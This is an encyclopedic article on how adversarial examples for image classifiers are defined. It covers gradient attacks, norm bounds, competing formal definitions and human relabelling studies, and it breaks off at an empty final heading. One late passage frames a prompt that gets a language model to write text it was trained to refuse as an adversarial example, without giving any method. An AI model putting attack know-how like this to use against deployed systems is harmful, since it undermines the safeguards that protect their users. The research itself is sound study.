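# The definition of adversarial examples in neural network classifiers

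## Classifiers, label sets and crafted perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, a neural network that labels a photograph correctly gives it a different label after a change too small for a person to see. Speech recognisers and malware detectors have the same weakness, but most of the research and most of the debate about definitions concern image classifiers.

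The word "wrong" in that description is difficult to apply, because a label can change without the new label being false, and an input can lie outside the task that the classifier learned. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, writes that "adversarial example" has no standard definition, offers the definition he prefers, and notes that usage has shifted over time.

### How a classifier assigns a label

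A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, its label set. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write it as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}. The input is a row of m pixel values, and the output is a number from 1 to k that identifies the label.

A neural network classifier assigns a label to an input in three steps. It first computes a score, called a logit, for every label. The softmax function then turns the scores z₁, …, zₖ into positive numbers that sum to one, by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), and developers read these numbers as probabilities. Finally, the classifier returns the label with the highest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish this output from the correct label, which is the label the input should receive under a stated task.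 The correct label is supplied by people rather than computed by the network.

The three steps cannot produce "none of the above", because the probabilities must sum to one over the list and the last step always returns a label from it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested this by feeding 10,000 images of random noise to classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset, with ten labels). They counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. One deep network with a softmax output made this error on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. When they replaced the softmax with ten independent outputs, the rate fell to 68%. A network of radial basis functions, which respond only near points the network has learned, made no such errors, though networks of this type generalise poorly.

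Classifiers also assign labels to noise very unevenly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, about half of the confident errors were "frog" and none were "airplane". A classifier can therefore respond systematically even to inputs that fit no label, and someone who knows the pattern can exploit it. Developers could add a label for rubbish or, as Goodfellow mentions, let the classifier refuse to answer, but the standard ImageNet classifiers do neither.

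Most experiments in this field use the ImageNet image collection. Its usual label set has 1,000 classes, which its makers took from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from the general to the specific. The classes are unevenly distributed, with 410 organisms, including 337 vertebrates, of which 218 are mammals, according to the table in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021). *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) puts the number of dog breeds at 130, while Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have …*, write of "over 110". A change in a classifier's label can therefore be a change from one dog breed to another.

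### How an attacker finds a perturbation

The basic problem fits on one line:

find d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

Here x is the original image, d is the crafted perturbation, ‖d‖ is its size and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. Choosing d at random works badly. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Crafted perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

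The attacker's guide is the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. During training, a developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise the loss or lower it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only that direction:

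d = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. Taking the sign makes full use of the bound, since each value moves as far as it may, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The attacker then clips any value that has left the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an ordinary 8-bit image.

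Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small shifts matter. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight changes the sum by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a tiny change to each can produce a large change in total. Random noise lacks this effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and the success of their one-step method is evidence for this.

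Taking a single step is fast but crude, and later methods take many smaller steps and clip the result after each. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier posed a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker chooses a label l and looks for the smallest perturbation d such that f(x + d) = l. They could not solve it exactly, so they used a numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for l.

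A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cat image, which a targeted attacker needs classified as, say, a dog, and an untargeted attacker as anything other than "cat". The gradient method works for both. To reach a chosen label t, the attacker computes the loss for t and changes the pixels to lower it, as the formulas in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) show. The distinction matters in practice. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder at a secure building needs the face recognition system to identify him as someone with access, and gains nothing from being misidentified as anyone else.

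### What a norm bound means for pixels

The size ‖d‖ can mean several things. Carlini and Wagner list three measures in common use, all of them norms:

- L₀ counts the pixels that changed, however much each one changed.
- L₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, taken over all pixel values.
- L∞, the max norm, is the largest change to any single value.

The L₀ and L∞ norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Turning one black pixel white gives an L₀ of 1 and an L∞ of 1, the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving every value of a 299 by 299 image by 16 of its 255 brightness steps gives an L∞ of only 0.063, but an L₀ of 89,401. Much of the work on ImageNet uses L∞, and Inkawhich and colleagues set the bound at 16/255 in their experiments. Carlini and Wagner report that they could make Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images with far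 smaller changes, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

For Goodfellow, the purpose of the bound is to keep labels correct, though many readers take it as a promise that nobody will notice the change. Asking people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from the nearby original, and the bound has to be tight enough for the copied label to be reliable. He would prefer the largest ε that keeps the class the same.

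The basic formula compares f(x + d) with f(x), two outputs of the same classifier, without using the correct label of either image. Treating a changed output as an error therefore assumes that the classifier was right about x and that the perturbation didn't change the correct label. Szegedy and colleagues state that the second assumption normally holds for imperceptibly small changes. On the first, Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who will accept any wrong label need not change the image at all in the other 20% of cases.

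### History

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. They perturbed photographs until AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich", and they found that perturbations computed on one network often worked on another. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks earlier that year. The fast gradient method followed in 2014 and made such inputs quick to compute. Many of the defences proposed in response failed. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but in 2016 Carlini and Wagner presented new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

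Research on adversarial examples broadened in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues argued that the literature on defences had focused on small perturbations without showing that real attackers are limited to them, and another group at Google showed that an attacker could make a classifier perform a different task altogether. In 2021 and 2022, researchers studied how well attacks transfer between classifiers with different label sets, and whether changing the output to a closely related label should count as a successful attack. The earlier idea of adversarial examples as small perturbations is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, opens with a picture of a panda and a small, well-crafted change that yields an incorrect output.

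### A panda, a mug and three squares

Three examples recur throughout the debate about what counts as an error.

Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph of a panda and changed its pixel values by an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, then labelled it "gibbon", according to the caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). This was a mistake by the standard of the task the classifier had learned, because the picture still shows a panda and anyone who looks at the two images would give them the same label.

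In *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022) discuss a hypothetical attacked picture of a mug that a classifier labels either "cup" or "turnip". Both outputs are mistakes if they must exactly match the recorded label. Zhao, Dang and Larson defend judging them by meaning instead, which makes "turnip" a mistake but "cup" hardly one. The judgment also depends on the label set. "Cup" is at best the second-best answer if mugs and cups have separate labels, but no better answer exists if the set has only "cup".

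*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) placed a small picture of white squares inside a computed frame and gave the combined image to an ImageNet classifier. The intended output for three squares is "white shark", which the attacker reads as "three" under a list agreed beforehand; "ostrich" stands for ten. As an ImageNet label, "white shark" is wrong because the picture contains no shark. Almost any other label would also be wrong, since the label set has no entry for a number of squares and the classifier cannot decline to answer. In the counting task, however, "white shark" is the right answer, and a label that the attacker reads as "four" would be a mistake.

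People's judgement does not settle all three cases. Goodfellow treats human labels as perhaps the best available approximation to the truth in object recognition, but not as its definition, because people fall for optical illusions. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) adds that a perturbed image is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene, and that its true object class is hard to say. This is a small problem for the panda, which can be labelled from an almost identical photograph, but the framed squares have no such photograph.

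### "Source" and "target"

The literature uses "source" and "target" in three senses, and some papers use more than one. For a single image, the source class is what the image shows and the target class is what the attacker wants the classifier to output. The words also apply to classifiers. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model may compute a perturbation on another classifier, the source model, and hope that it transfers. Zhao and colleagues write of a "target model" and a "target label" side by side, and Inkawhich and colleagues apply both words to models and to classes. Finally, in research on reusing networks, the source task is the one a network learned first and the target task is the one it learns later.

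The senses can collide. Elsayed and colleagues call the network they reprogram the "target model", yet in the vocabulary of reuse, what that network learned is the source task. They avoid the clash by speaking of an "original task" and an "adversarial task". Separate words for each sense remove the ambiguity:

| What the words refer to | "Source" | "Target" | Wording used here |
|---|---|---|---|
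| Labels of one image | What the unperturbed image shows | What the attacker wants as output | Original label; chosen label |
| Classifiers | The one used to compute the perturbation | The one the attacker wants to affect | Surrogate classifier; attacked classifier |
| Tasks | The one the classifier learned | The one someone makes it perform | Original task; new task |

The output label is the label the attacked classifier returns for the perturbed input. In a successful targeted attack, it matches the chosen label.

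## The definitions of an adversarial example in use

Researchers define adversarial examples in two main ways. Some definitions depend on who made the input and for what purpose. Others compare the label the classifier gives after the perturbation with a reference label it ought to match, regardless of who made the input or why. Both approaches cover the panda image that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon", but many other inputs count as adversarial under only one of them. Researchers who share an approach still disagree about the details.

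### Definitions by intent

The definition that Goodfellow prefers comes from a blog post he wrote with five co-authors, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). It describes adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues adopted this wording in 2018. For them, an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, not because it has some special property. They note that most of the literature uses the term more narrowly. The definition also applies beyond neural networks, since an adversary can design an input to fool a hand-written algorithm or a person.

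Goodfellow's usage changed between 2014 and 2017. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as items from a dataset altered by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The 2017 definition doesn't require the input to come from a dataset, the change to be small or the model to be confident.

An adversarial example need not be a slightly altered copy of another input. Goodfellow's illustration is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". Nobody had computed a perturbation, but the photograph counts because he went out of his way to find a strange setting that would fool the model.

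The definition judges mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human perception. Goodfellow hopes for systems that are harder to fool than people. A definition based on human perception would count such a system's answers as mistakes whenever the system was right and people were wrong.

Under Goodfellow's definition, an input designed to fool a classifier is an adversarial example even if the classifier labels it correctly. He includes failed attacks because researchers want to report an error rate on adversarial examples, and that rate would always be 100% if only successful attacks counted. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, include only inputs that someone crafted to cause a wrong answer and that succeed in causing one. Researchers who use this definition can instead report the share of attempts that produce an adversarial example.

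Without a limit on size, the definition leaves open what an attacker is able to do. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the rules of the game, and they distinguish five kinds of constraint:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an input and may make only changes that a person cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives an input and may alter it visibly, provided it still shows the same content, such as the same person.
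- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that would look real to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as a picture of some cat, or malware that still works.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a copyright filter. The fight must remain watchable, but viewers will accept cropping or a wide border, so limiting the perturbation to a small ε would be the wrong model of this attacker. Fenaux and Kerschbaum report that research has historically kept to indistinguishable and content-preserving perturbations, and has only recently extended to non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs. They call an adversarial example "grounded" if the attacker made it from a harmless original, which allows for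 other examples that have no original.

### Artificial inputs

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, replaces the attacker's intention with a condition on the input. An input is an adversarial example if the classifier's label differs from people's prevailing judgement and the input does not occur naturally. An input occurs naturally if the process that generates images for the task would produce it with non-negligible probability. A scanner that collects handwritten digits, for example, rarely produces a picture of a tiger.

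Meng and Chen give two reasons for excluding natural inputs. First, every classifier will misclassify some natural images, and researchers already call these failures test errors. Second, finding such images by brute force would take enormous labour, because people would have to collect and label them. A photograph of a printed attacked image is still not natural in their sense, because the task's normal process did not generate it.

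Meng and Chen's definition differs from Goodfellow's on the apple in the mesh bag. If odd phone photographs belong to the task, the picture is a natural input and the wrong tag is an ordinary test error, no matter how hard Goodfellow searched for it. The definitions also disagree about optical illusions. If someone draws two equal lines that most people see as unequal, a classifier that labels them "equal" is correct but conflicts with the prevailing judgement. Meng and Chen's definition therefore counts an artificial drawing of this kind as an adversarial example. The label is correct under Goodfellow's standard, so an attacker who hoped for "unequal" has failed.

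In their discussion of distance measures, Meng and Chen write that adversarial examples should by definition look the same to people as their normal counterparts, but their formal definition does not include this condition.

### Three comparisons of labels

Intent is hard to put into a formula. Theorists instead compare labels, and they have done so in three ways that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separated and named. Let h be the classifier and c the correct labelling, a function that gives every input its correct label. Let x be the original input and x′ a perturbed input within the allowed distance r. Each definition compares h(x′), the label after the perturbation, with a different reference:

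- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's label differs from the one it gave to the original.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's label differs from the correct label of the original.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier's label differs from the correct label of the perturbed input itself.

The name "corrupted instance" reflects the idea that x′ is a damaged copy of x and that the classifier should recover the label of x. The "error region" is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and the attacker tries to push x into it.

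Each definition yields two measurements. Adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one successful x′ within distance r. For the error region, this is

Risk(r) = Pr[there is an x′ within r of x such that h(x′) ≠ c(x′)],

which becomes the ordinary error rate when r is zero. Robustness is the average distance from x to the nearest successful x′.

Both measurements depend only on whether a suitable x′ exists, though Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding it may be computationally infeasible. The formal definitions don't require an attacker, so a natural photograph can satisfy one of them without satisfying the definition by intent. A failed attack satisfies only the definition by intent.

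### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single numerical score. The correct label is 1 for scores of 0 or more and 0 for negative scores. The classifier has learned the wrong threshold and outputs 1 only for scores of 0.3 or more, so its error region runs from 0 up to 0.3. The attacker may change a score by at most 0.5.

| Move from x to x′ | h(x) | h(x′) | c(x) | c(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
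|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| −0.1 to 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.1 to 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | no |

The move from 0.4 to 0.2 resembles the panda example. The correct label stays the same but the classifier's answer changes from right to wrong, so all three definitions count the result as an adversarial example.

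When the score moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the classifier outputs 0 both times, but the correct label changes from 0 to 1. The second output is therefore wrong, and the changed input counts as an adversarial example only under the error-region definition.

The move from −0.1 to 0.35 also changes the correct label, but here the classifier's label changes with it and is right at both points. The attack still succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the same definitions, an attacker would succeed by redrawing a 3 until it became an 8 and the classifier correctly read it as an 8.

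The classifier is wrong on the original input, 0.1, and moving the input to 0.35 corrects the error. Under the prediction-change definition, this is still an adversarial example because the output changed.

The measured risk also depends on the definition. Suppose scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Under the error-region definition, a score is vulnerable if it lies between −0.5 and 0.8, so the risk is 65%. Under each of the other two definitions, the vulnerable scores run from −0.2 to 0.8, so the risk is 50%.

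If a developer repairs the classifier by moving its threshold to 0, it makes no mistakes and the error-region risk falls to zero. The risk under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions is still 50%, because a correct classifier has to switch labels at 0 and every score within 0.5 of that point can cross it. Anyone who relied on those two figures would conclude that the repair had achieved nothing. Diochnos and colleagues point out more generally that if h equals c, the error-region definition gives zero risk and infinite robustness, while under the other definitions the classifier may appear easy to attack.

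### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues name the two assumptions that make a changed output an error. "Initial correctness" is h(x) = c(x), and "truth proximity" is c(x) = c(x′) for nearby inputs x and x′. If both hold, the three definitions coincide. If only truth proximity holds, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions still coincide, but the prediction-change definition can differ from them, as it does for the move from 0.1 to 0.35.

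Work on imperceptible perturbations could therefore leave its definition unstated with little harm. But the assumptions do not always hold, and Diochnos and colleagues constructed a simple setting in which the difference is large.

Their inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, and both h and c are monotone conjunctions, rules that output yes if every bit on a list is 1 and no otherwise. Suppose the correct rule, c, lists 5 bits and the learned rule, h, lists 100. Changing h's output from no to yes means setting all 100 bits to 1, and about half of them are 0 in a random string. The average distance under prediction change is therefore about 50 flips, by the formula |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the number of bits on h's list. Reaching the error region takes at most 6 flips, because the attacker only has to set c's 5 bits to 1, so that the correct answer is yes, and if necessary set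 one of the other bits on h's list to 0, so that h outputs no.

The learned rule therefore looks very robust under the prediction-change definition, even though an attacker can make it wrong with a few flips. It looks similarly robust under the corrupted-instance definition. This case is plausible for this type of problem, because FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, often produces rules that list far too many bits. Photographs are a different type of problem, and Diochnos and colleagues do not claim that their bounds apply to them.

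Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a mistake. However, researchers usually cannot apply it. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, note that perturbed inputs normally have no labels of their own, so c(x′) is unknown, and they use the corrupted-instance definition instead. They reject prediction change as a measure of overall quality because a useless network can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a classifier that outputs 0 for every score never changes its prediction, but it is wrong about half of them.

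These positions can be reconciled by separating the definition of an adversarial example from the methods used to estimate risk. Diochnos and colleagues make this distinction, and they allow that the other definitions may serve as approximations when the correct label of x′ is unavailable. Copying the label from a nearby original is one such approximation. It fails when truth proximity does not hold, and the measured results don't reveal the failure.

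Some researchers build the condition into the definition. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) counts a perturbed input as adversarial only if the classifier's label differs from the original label y while y remains the most probable label for that input under the true data distribution. The paper uses this definition to dispute an argument that no model can be both accurate and robust on certain datasets. In its simplified version of the argument, a data point at 0 has the label 1 and an attacker moves it to ε, which seems to defeat any classifier. Under the stricter definition, the moved point is not adversarial because 1 is no longer its most probable label. Diochnos and colleagues likewise link the corrupted-instance definition to a proof that correctness can conflict with robustness. At least part of the supposed trade-off therefore depends on counting correct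 answers as failures. Diochnos and colleagues also mention a "strong" version of the definition, in which x′ must meet both the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions. Of the four moves in the table, only 0.4 to 0.2 meets both.

### Inputs with no proper label

The formal definitions so far assume that every input has a correct label, but random noise has none. Petersen and Zech (2024) add a class for such inputs in their textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. Their classifier h outputs −1 or 1, but the correct labelling g can also take the value 0, for inputs that neither label fits. These inputs form the "nonrelevant class".

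In their definition, x′ is an adversarial example to x with perturbation δ if three conditions hold:

1. The distance between x and x′ is at most δ.
2. The product g(x)g(x′) is greater than zero.
3. The classifier is right about x and wrong about x′.

The product is positive only if both inputs have the same correct label and neither is nonrelevant. The inequality therefore excludes perturbations that change the correct label or turn a picture into nonsense. For example, a digit smeared until nobody could read it is not an adversarial example, whatever the classifier outputs. With −1 in place of the label 0, the only move between scores in the table that qualifies is again the one from 0.4 to 0.2.

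Petersen and Zech use these conditions, which limit how far an attacker can move x, to derive when adversarial examples must exist. If both the classifier and the correct labelling are linear, an adversarial example exists whenever x is farther from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's boundary. The score of 0.4, for example, is 0.1 from the classifier's threshold and 0.4 from the true one, so the attacker can cross the first without crossing the second. Petersen and Zech prove a related result for networks built from ReLU units, which behave linearly within separate regions of the input space. For these networks, x must also be far enough from the nearest nonrelevant input.

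Whether a classifier has adversarial examples can depend on how much of the input space one declares nonrelevant. Petersen and Zech consider a Bayes classifier, which gives the most probable label to every input that the data can contain. This classifier has no adversarial examples if all other inputs are nonrelevant, but if some of those inputs have a proper label, it can have adversarial examples among them, even though no classifier does better on the data. A classifier that makes mistakes on the data may still have no adversarial examples, provided its mistakes lie far from every input it classifies correctly.

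Other researchers also allow for inputs that no label fits, but definitions differ on whether such inputs can be adversarial examples. Meng and Chen let people's judgement return a special symbol, ⊥, for an input that is unlikely to come from the task. Noise isn't a natural input for a classifier of handwritten digits, and no digit equals ⊥, so a noise image is an adversarial example whichever digit the classifier outputs. Petersen and Zech's definition excludes the same image, because the classifier isn't judged on inputs in their extra class. Meng and Chen instead treat "none of these" as the right answer and the classifier's inability to give it as a cause of error, so their defence includes a detector that can reject an input. *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering* (2018) has a comparable extra label, "non", and calls an input for which no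 label is appropriate a "nonsense input". The choice of definition affects every input that falls outside a classifier's label set, including the framed squares of Elsayed and colleagues.

### Originals that the classifier gets wrong

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, raise a difficulty with the definition they describe as the most intuitive and widely accepted. Their paper belongs to research on probabilistic robustness, which measures the share of an input's neighbours that a classifier gets wrong rather than whether it gets any wrong. Under the definition they discuss, the classifier labels x correctly but gives a neighbour x′ within ε a label other than the correct label of x. This is the corrupted-instance definition with the added requirement that the classifier label x correctly.

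Mu and Lim ask what happens if the classifier is wrong about the original but right about a neighbour, as in the move from 0.1 to 0.35. This move does not satisfy the definition, because the classifier already mislabels 0.1. The reverse move, from 0.35 to 0.1, does satisfy it. The score of 0.1 is therefore either an ordinary mistake or an adversarial example, depending on which score the researcher calls the original. They ask whether the original should then count as the "adversarial" point from its neighbour's perspective. They leave the question open and keep the definition, which they do not regard as flawed.

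The ambiguity arises because the formal condition allows any input to be the "original". The definition by intent avoids it, because the score of 0.1 is not an adversarial example unless someone designed it to fool the classifier. The error-region definition is also unambiguous, since 0.1 lies in the error region wherever the attacker started. In a benchmark, the original is by convention the image in the test set. This convention affects the reported numbers. Mu and Lim's comparison of measures shows that adversarial accuracy requires a correct label for the original, while probabilistic robustness does not emphasize this.

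### Inputs that people cannot tell apart

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, bases his definition on indiscriminability, a notion he takes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Two inputs are indiscriminable to a subject at a given time if the subject cannot then activate the knowledge that they are distinct. Kamberov calls such inputs Doppelgängers, and adversarial Doppelgängers if a classifier gives them different labels. The definition uses neither correct labels nor pixel distances. Because the term applies to both members of the pair, Mu and Lim's question about which of two neighbours is the adversarial one does not arise.

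Kamberov opens with two cat pictures that most people cannot tell apart. MobileNetV2, an image classifier, labels one a tabby and the other a Persian. He contrasts this pair with a picture of a Labrador that the same classifier labels "Weimaraner" after a fast-gradient perturbation. The perturbed picture is an adversarial example in the usual sense, but it is not a Doppelgänger because people can easily tell it from the original. Kamberov holds that most known adversarial examples are visibly different in this way, and that no evidence shows that norms such as L₂ or L∞ can fully capture which images people can tell apart.

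Under this definition, adversarial Doppelgängers are unavoidable in some tasks. Suppose that people notice a difference in brightness only when it reaches 10%. They cannot tell a lamp of brightness 100 from one of 108, or 108 from 116, but they can tell 100 from 116. A chain of such small steps can lead from a dim lamp to a bright one, so a classifier that sorts lamps into "dim" and "bright" must give different labels to two lamps that look identical. Kamberov proves that in a case like this every classifier that uses at least two labels has adversarial Doppelgängers, and robust training cannot remove them.

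He concludes that the task is then at fault, and calls such a classification problem "not well defined". More generally, he groups together all inputs that a chain of Doppelgängers connects. If there are more labels than groups, every classifier that uses all its labels must have adversarial Doppelgängers. Otherwise, classifiers without any exist, though they may be very rare.

Kamberov's definition is a form of prediction change in which human discrimination replaces the bound r. It shares the weakness of the prediction-change definition, since the repaired score classifier makes no mistakes but would have adversarial Doppelgängers around 0 if people could not tell −0.01 from 0.01. An advantage of Kamberov's definition is that researchers don't need to know the correct label of a perturbed image, though they do need to know what people can discriminate, which varies with the subject, the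 time and the context. Kamberov names the study of just-noticeable differences as one of the few areas with empirical support for claims about what people can discriminate.

### Broader usage in alignment research

Researchers concerned with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, also apply the term to systems that assign no labels. The 2017 post by OpenAI presents adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers can work on in the short term, and it discusses agents trained to play video games as well as image classifiers. Perturbations too subtle for a person to perceive can cause such an agent to move its paddle down in Pong when it should move up. This action is a mistake because the designers intended a different one. By the same reasoning, a prompt that leads a language model to write text its developers trained it to refuse to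 write would be an adversarial example, even though there is no set of labels and the prompt may not be an altered version of another.

Gilmer and colleagues start from the same sentence but use it more narrowly. They assume that an attacker succeeds only by causing a labelling error. If an attacker can reach the same goal more easily without one, they take this as a sign that research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about that system's security.

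## Perturbations that change the correct label

Researchers can safely give an attacked image the original's correct label only if truth proximity holds, meaning that small perturbations do not change the correct label. They can test this assumption by showing people the perturbed image and asking what they see. The answers depend on the size of the perturbation, how long people look and which answers they are allowed to give.

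### Invariance-based examples

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the term "adversarial example" covers at least two different failures. They define both with a classifier G and an "oracle" O, which always gives the correct label:

- **Perturbation-based example:** G(x′) differs from G(x) by more than a set amount, although O(x′) = O(x).
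- **Invariance-based example:** G(x′) = G(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

G can stand for the final label, the logits or the output of an inner layer. Both definitions also require that an adversary's algorithm made x′ from x, which separates attacks from ordinary test errors.

In the earlier example with numerical scores, an attacker's move from −0.1 to 0.1 is invariance-based. The result is a mistake under the error-region definition, but a researcher who reuses the original label would record that the classifier resisted the attack.

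A classifier that gives every image the same label is immune to perturbation-based attacks but fully vulnerable to invariance-based ones. Jacobsen and colleagues show that a nearly perfect classifier can be vulnerable to both. In their example, each input is a point with 500 coordinates that lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The correct label depends on the point's distance from the centre, but the classifier ignores 10 of the coordinates when it measures this distance. It still labels almost all test points correctly, because 10 coordinates normally contribute very little to the distance.

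An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can leave the 490 measured coordinates alone and enlarge the other 10. For a typical point, the measured coordinates have a combined length of about 0.99 and the ignored ones about 0.14. Raising 0.14 to 0.84 puts the point on the outer sphere, since 0.99² + 0.84² is about 1.3². The classifier still computes 0.99 and outputs "inner". An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can shrink the measured coordinates and enlarge the ignored ones to compensate, which keeps the point on the outer sphere but changes the output to "inner". Invariance-based attacks fail on the outer sphere and perturbation-based attacks fail on the inner one, so a researcher who tried only one kind would wrongly conclude that one of the spheres was safe.

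Many defences train a classifier to keep its label constant within a distance ε of each training image. If the correct label changes within that distance, this trains the classifier to give wrong labels. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with the threshold at half brightness. Most pixels in the MNIST digits are already close to black or white, so changes below 0.5 per pixel rarely affect the output. But an attacker can use grey strokes to make people read a 1 as a 4, and the two images are identical once the classifier has converted them to black and white.

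### Digits that people relabel

Jacobsen and colleagues then built invariance-based examples automatically. Their L₀ attack, which tries to change few pixels, has four steps:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training digits that have other labels.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those digits within set limits, and choose the version closest to the 8. This might be a 3.
3. Find the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
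4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a generative network to pick the result that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

The attack changes 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. It does not use the classifier under attack, so it relies on the classifier keeping its original prediction. A simpler L∞ attack blends the original with an aligned digit from another class and changes each pixel value by at most 0.3.

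To find out whether the correct label had really changed, Jacobsen and colleagues asked 40 people to label the images, mixed with unmodified digits. Everyone labelled 98 of 100 unmodified digits correctly, and over 90% of people were right about the other two. The attacked digits divided opinion much more:

| Result for 100 attacked digits | L₀ attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of people agreed on a new label | 48 | 14 |
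| At least 70% agreed on the original label | 34 | 74 |
| Neither label reached 70% | 18 | 12 |
| The most common answer was a new label | 55 | 21 |

Jacobsen and colleagues use the last row as their success rate. Under the stricter 70% threshold, the figures are lower and some attacked digits have no clear label. Copying the original label would be wrong for the relabelled digits and doubtful for the unclear ones.

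The study gives weaker support to the claim that robust training makes classifiers more vulnerable to this attack. On the 55 successful L₀ examples, an undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time and a network defended against L₀ changes agreed 38% of the time, a difference of about nine images. Another defended classifier, Analysis by Synthesis, did slightly better than the undefended network, at 58%. On the successful L∞ examples, the undefended network was wrong every time, so the defended ones could not do worse.

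Handwritten digits are also unusually easy for the attacker, because removing a few strokes turns an 8 into a 3. Turning a panda into a gibbon would take a much larger edit. The L∞ bound of 0.3 is almost five times the 16/255 that Inkawhich and colleagues allow on ImageNet.

For photographs, Jacobsen and colleagues give an example rather than an experiment. An ImageNet picture labeled "tennis ball" also contains a strawberry. Removing the ball changes the picture by an L₂ distance of 23.2, while a perturbation that people can barely notice changes it by 24.3. Any L₂ bound that allows the second change therefore also allows the first. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the case is ambiguous because the original shows two objects. They advise researchers to set bounds carefully and warn that a single bound may not suit a whole dataset, since some pairs of digits are easier to confuse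 than others.

### Viewers with 63 milliseconds

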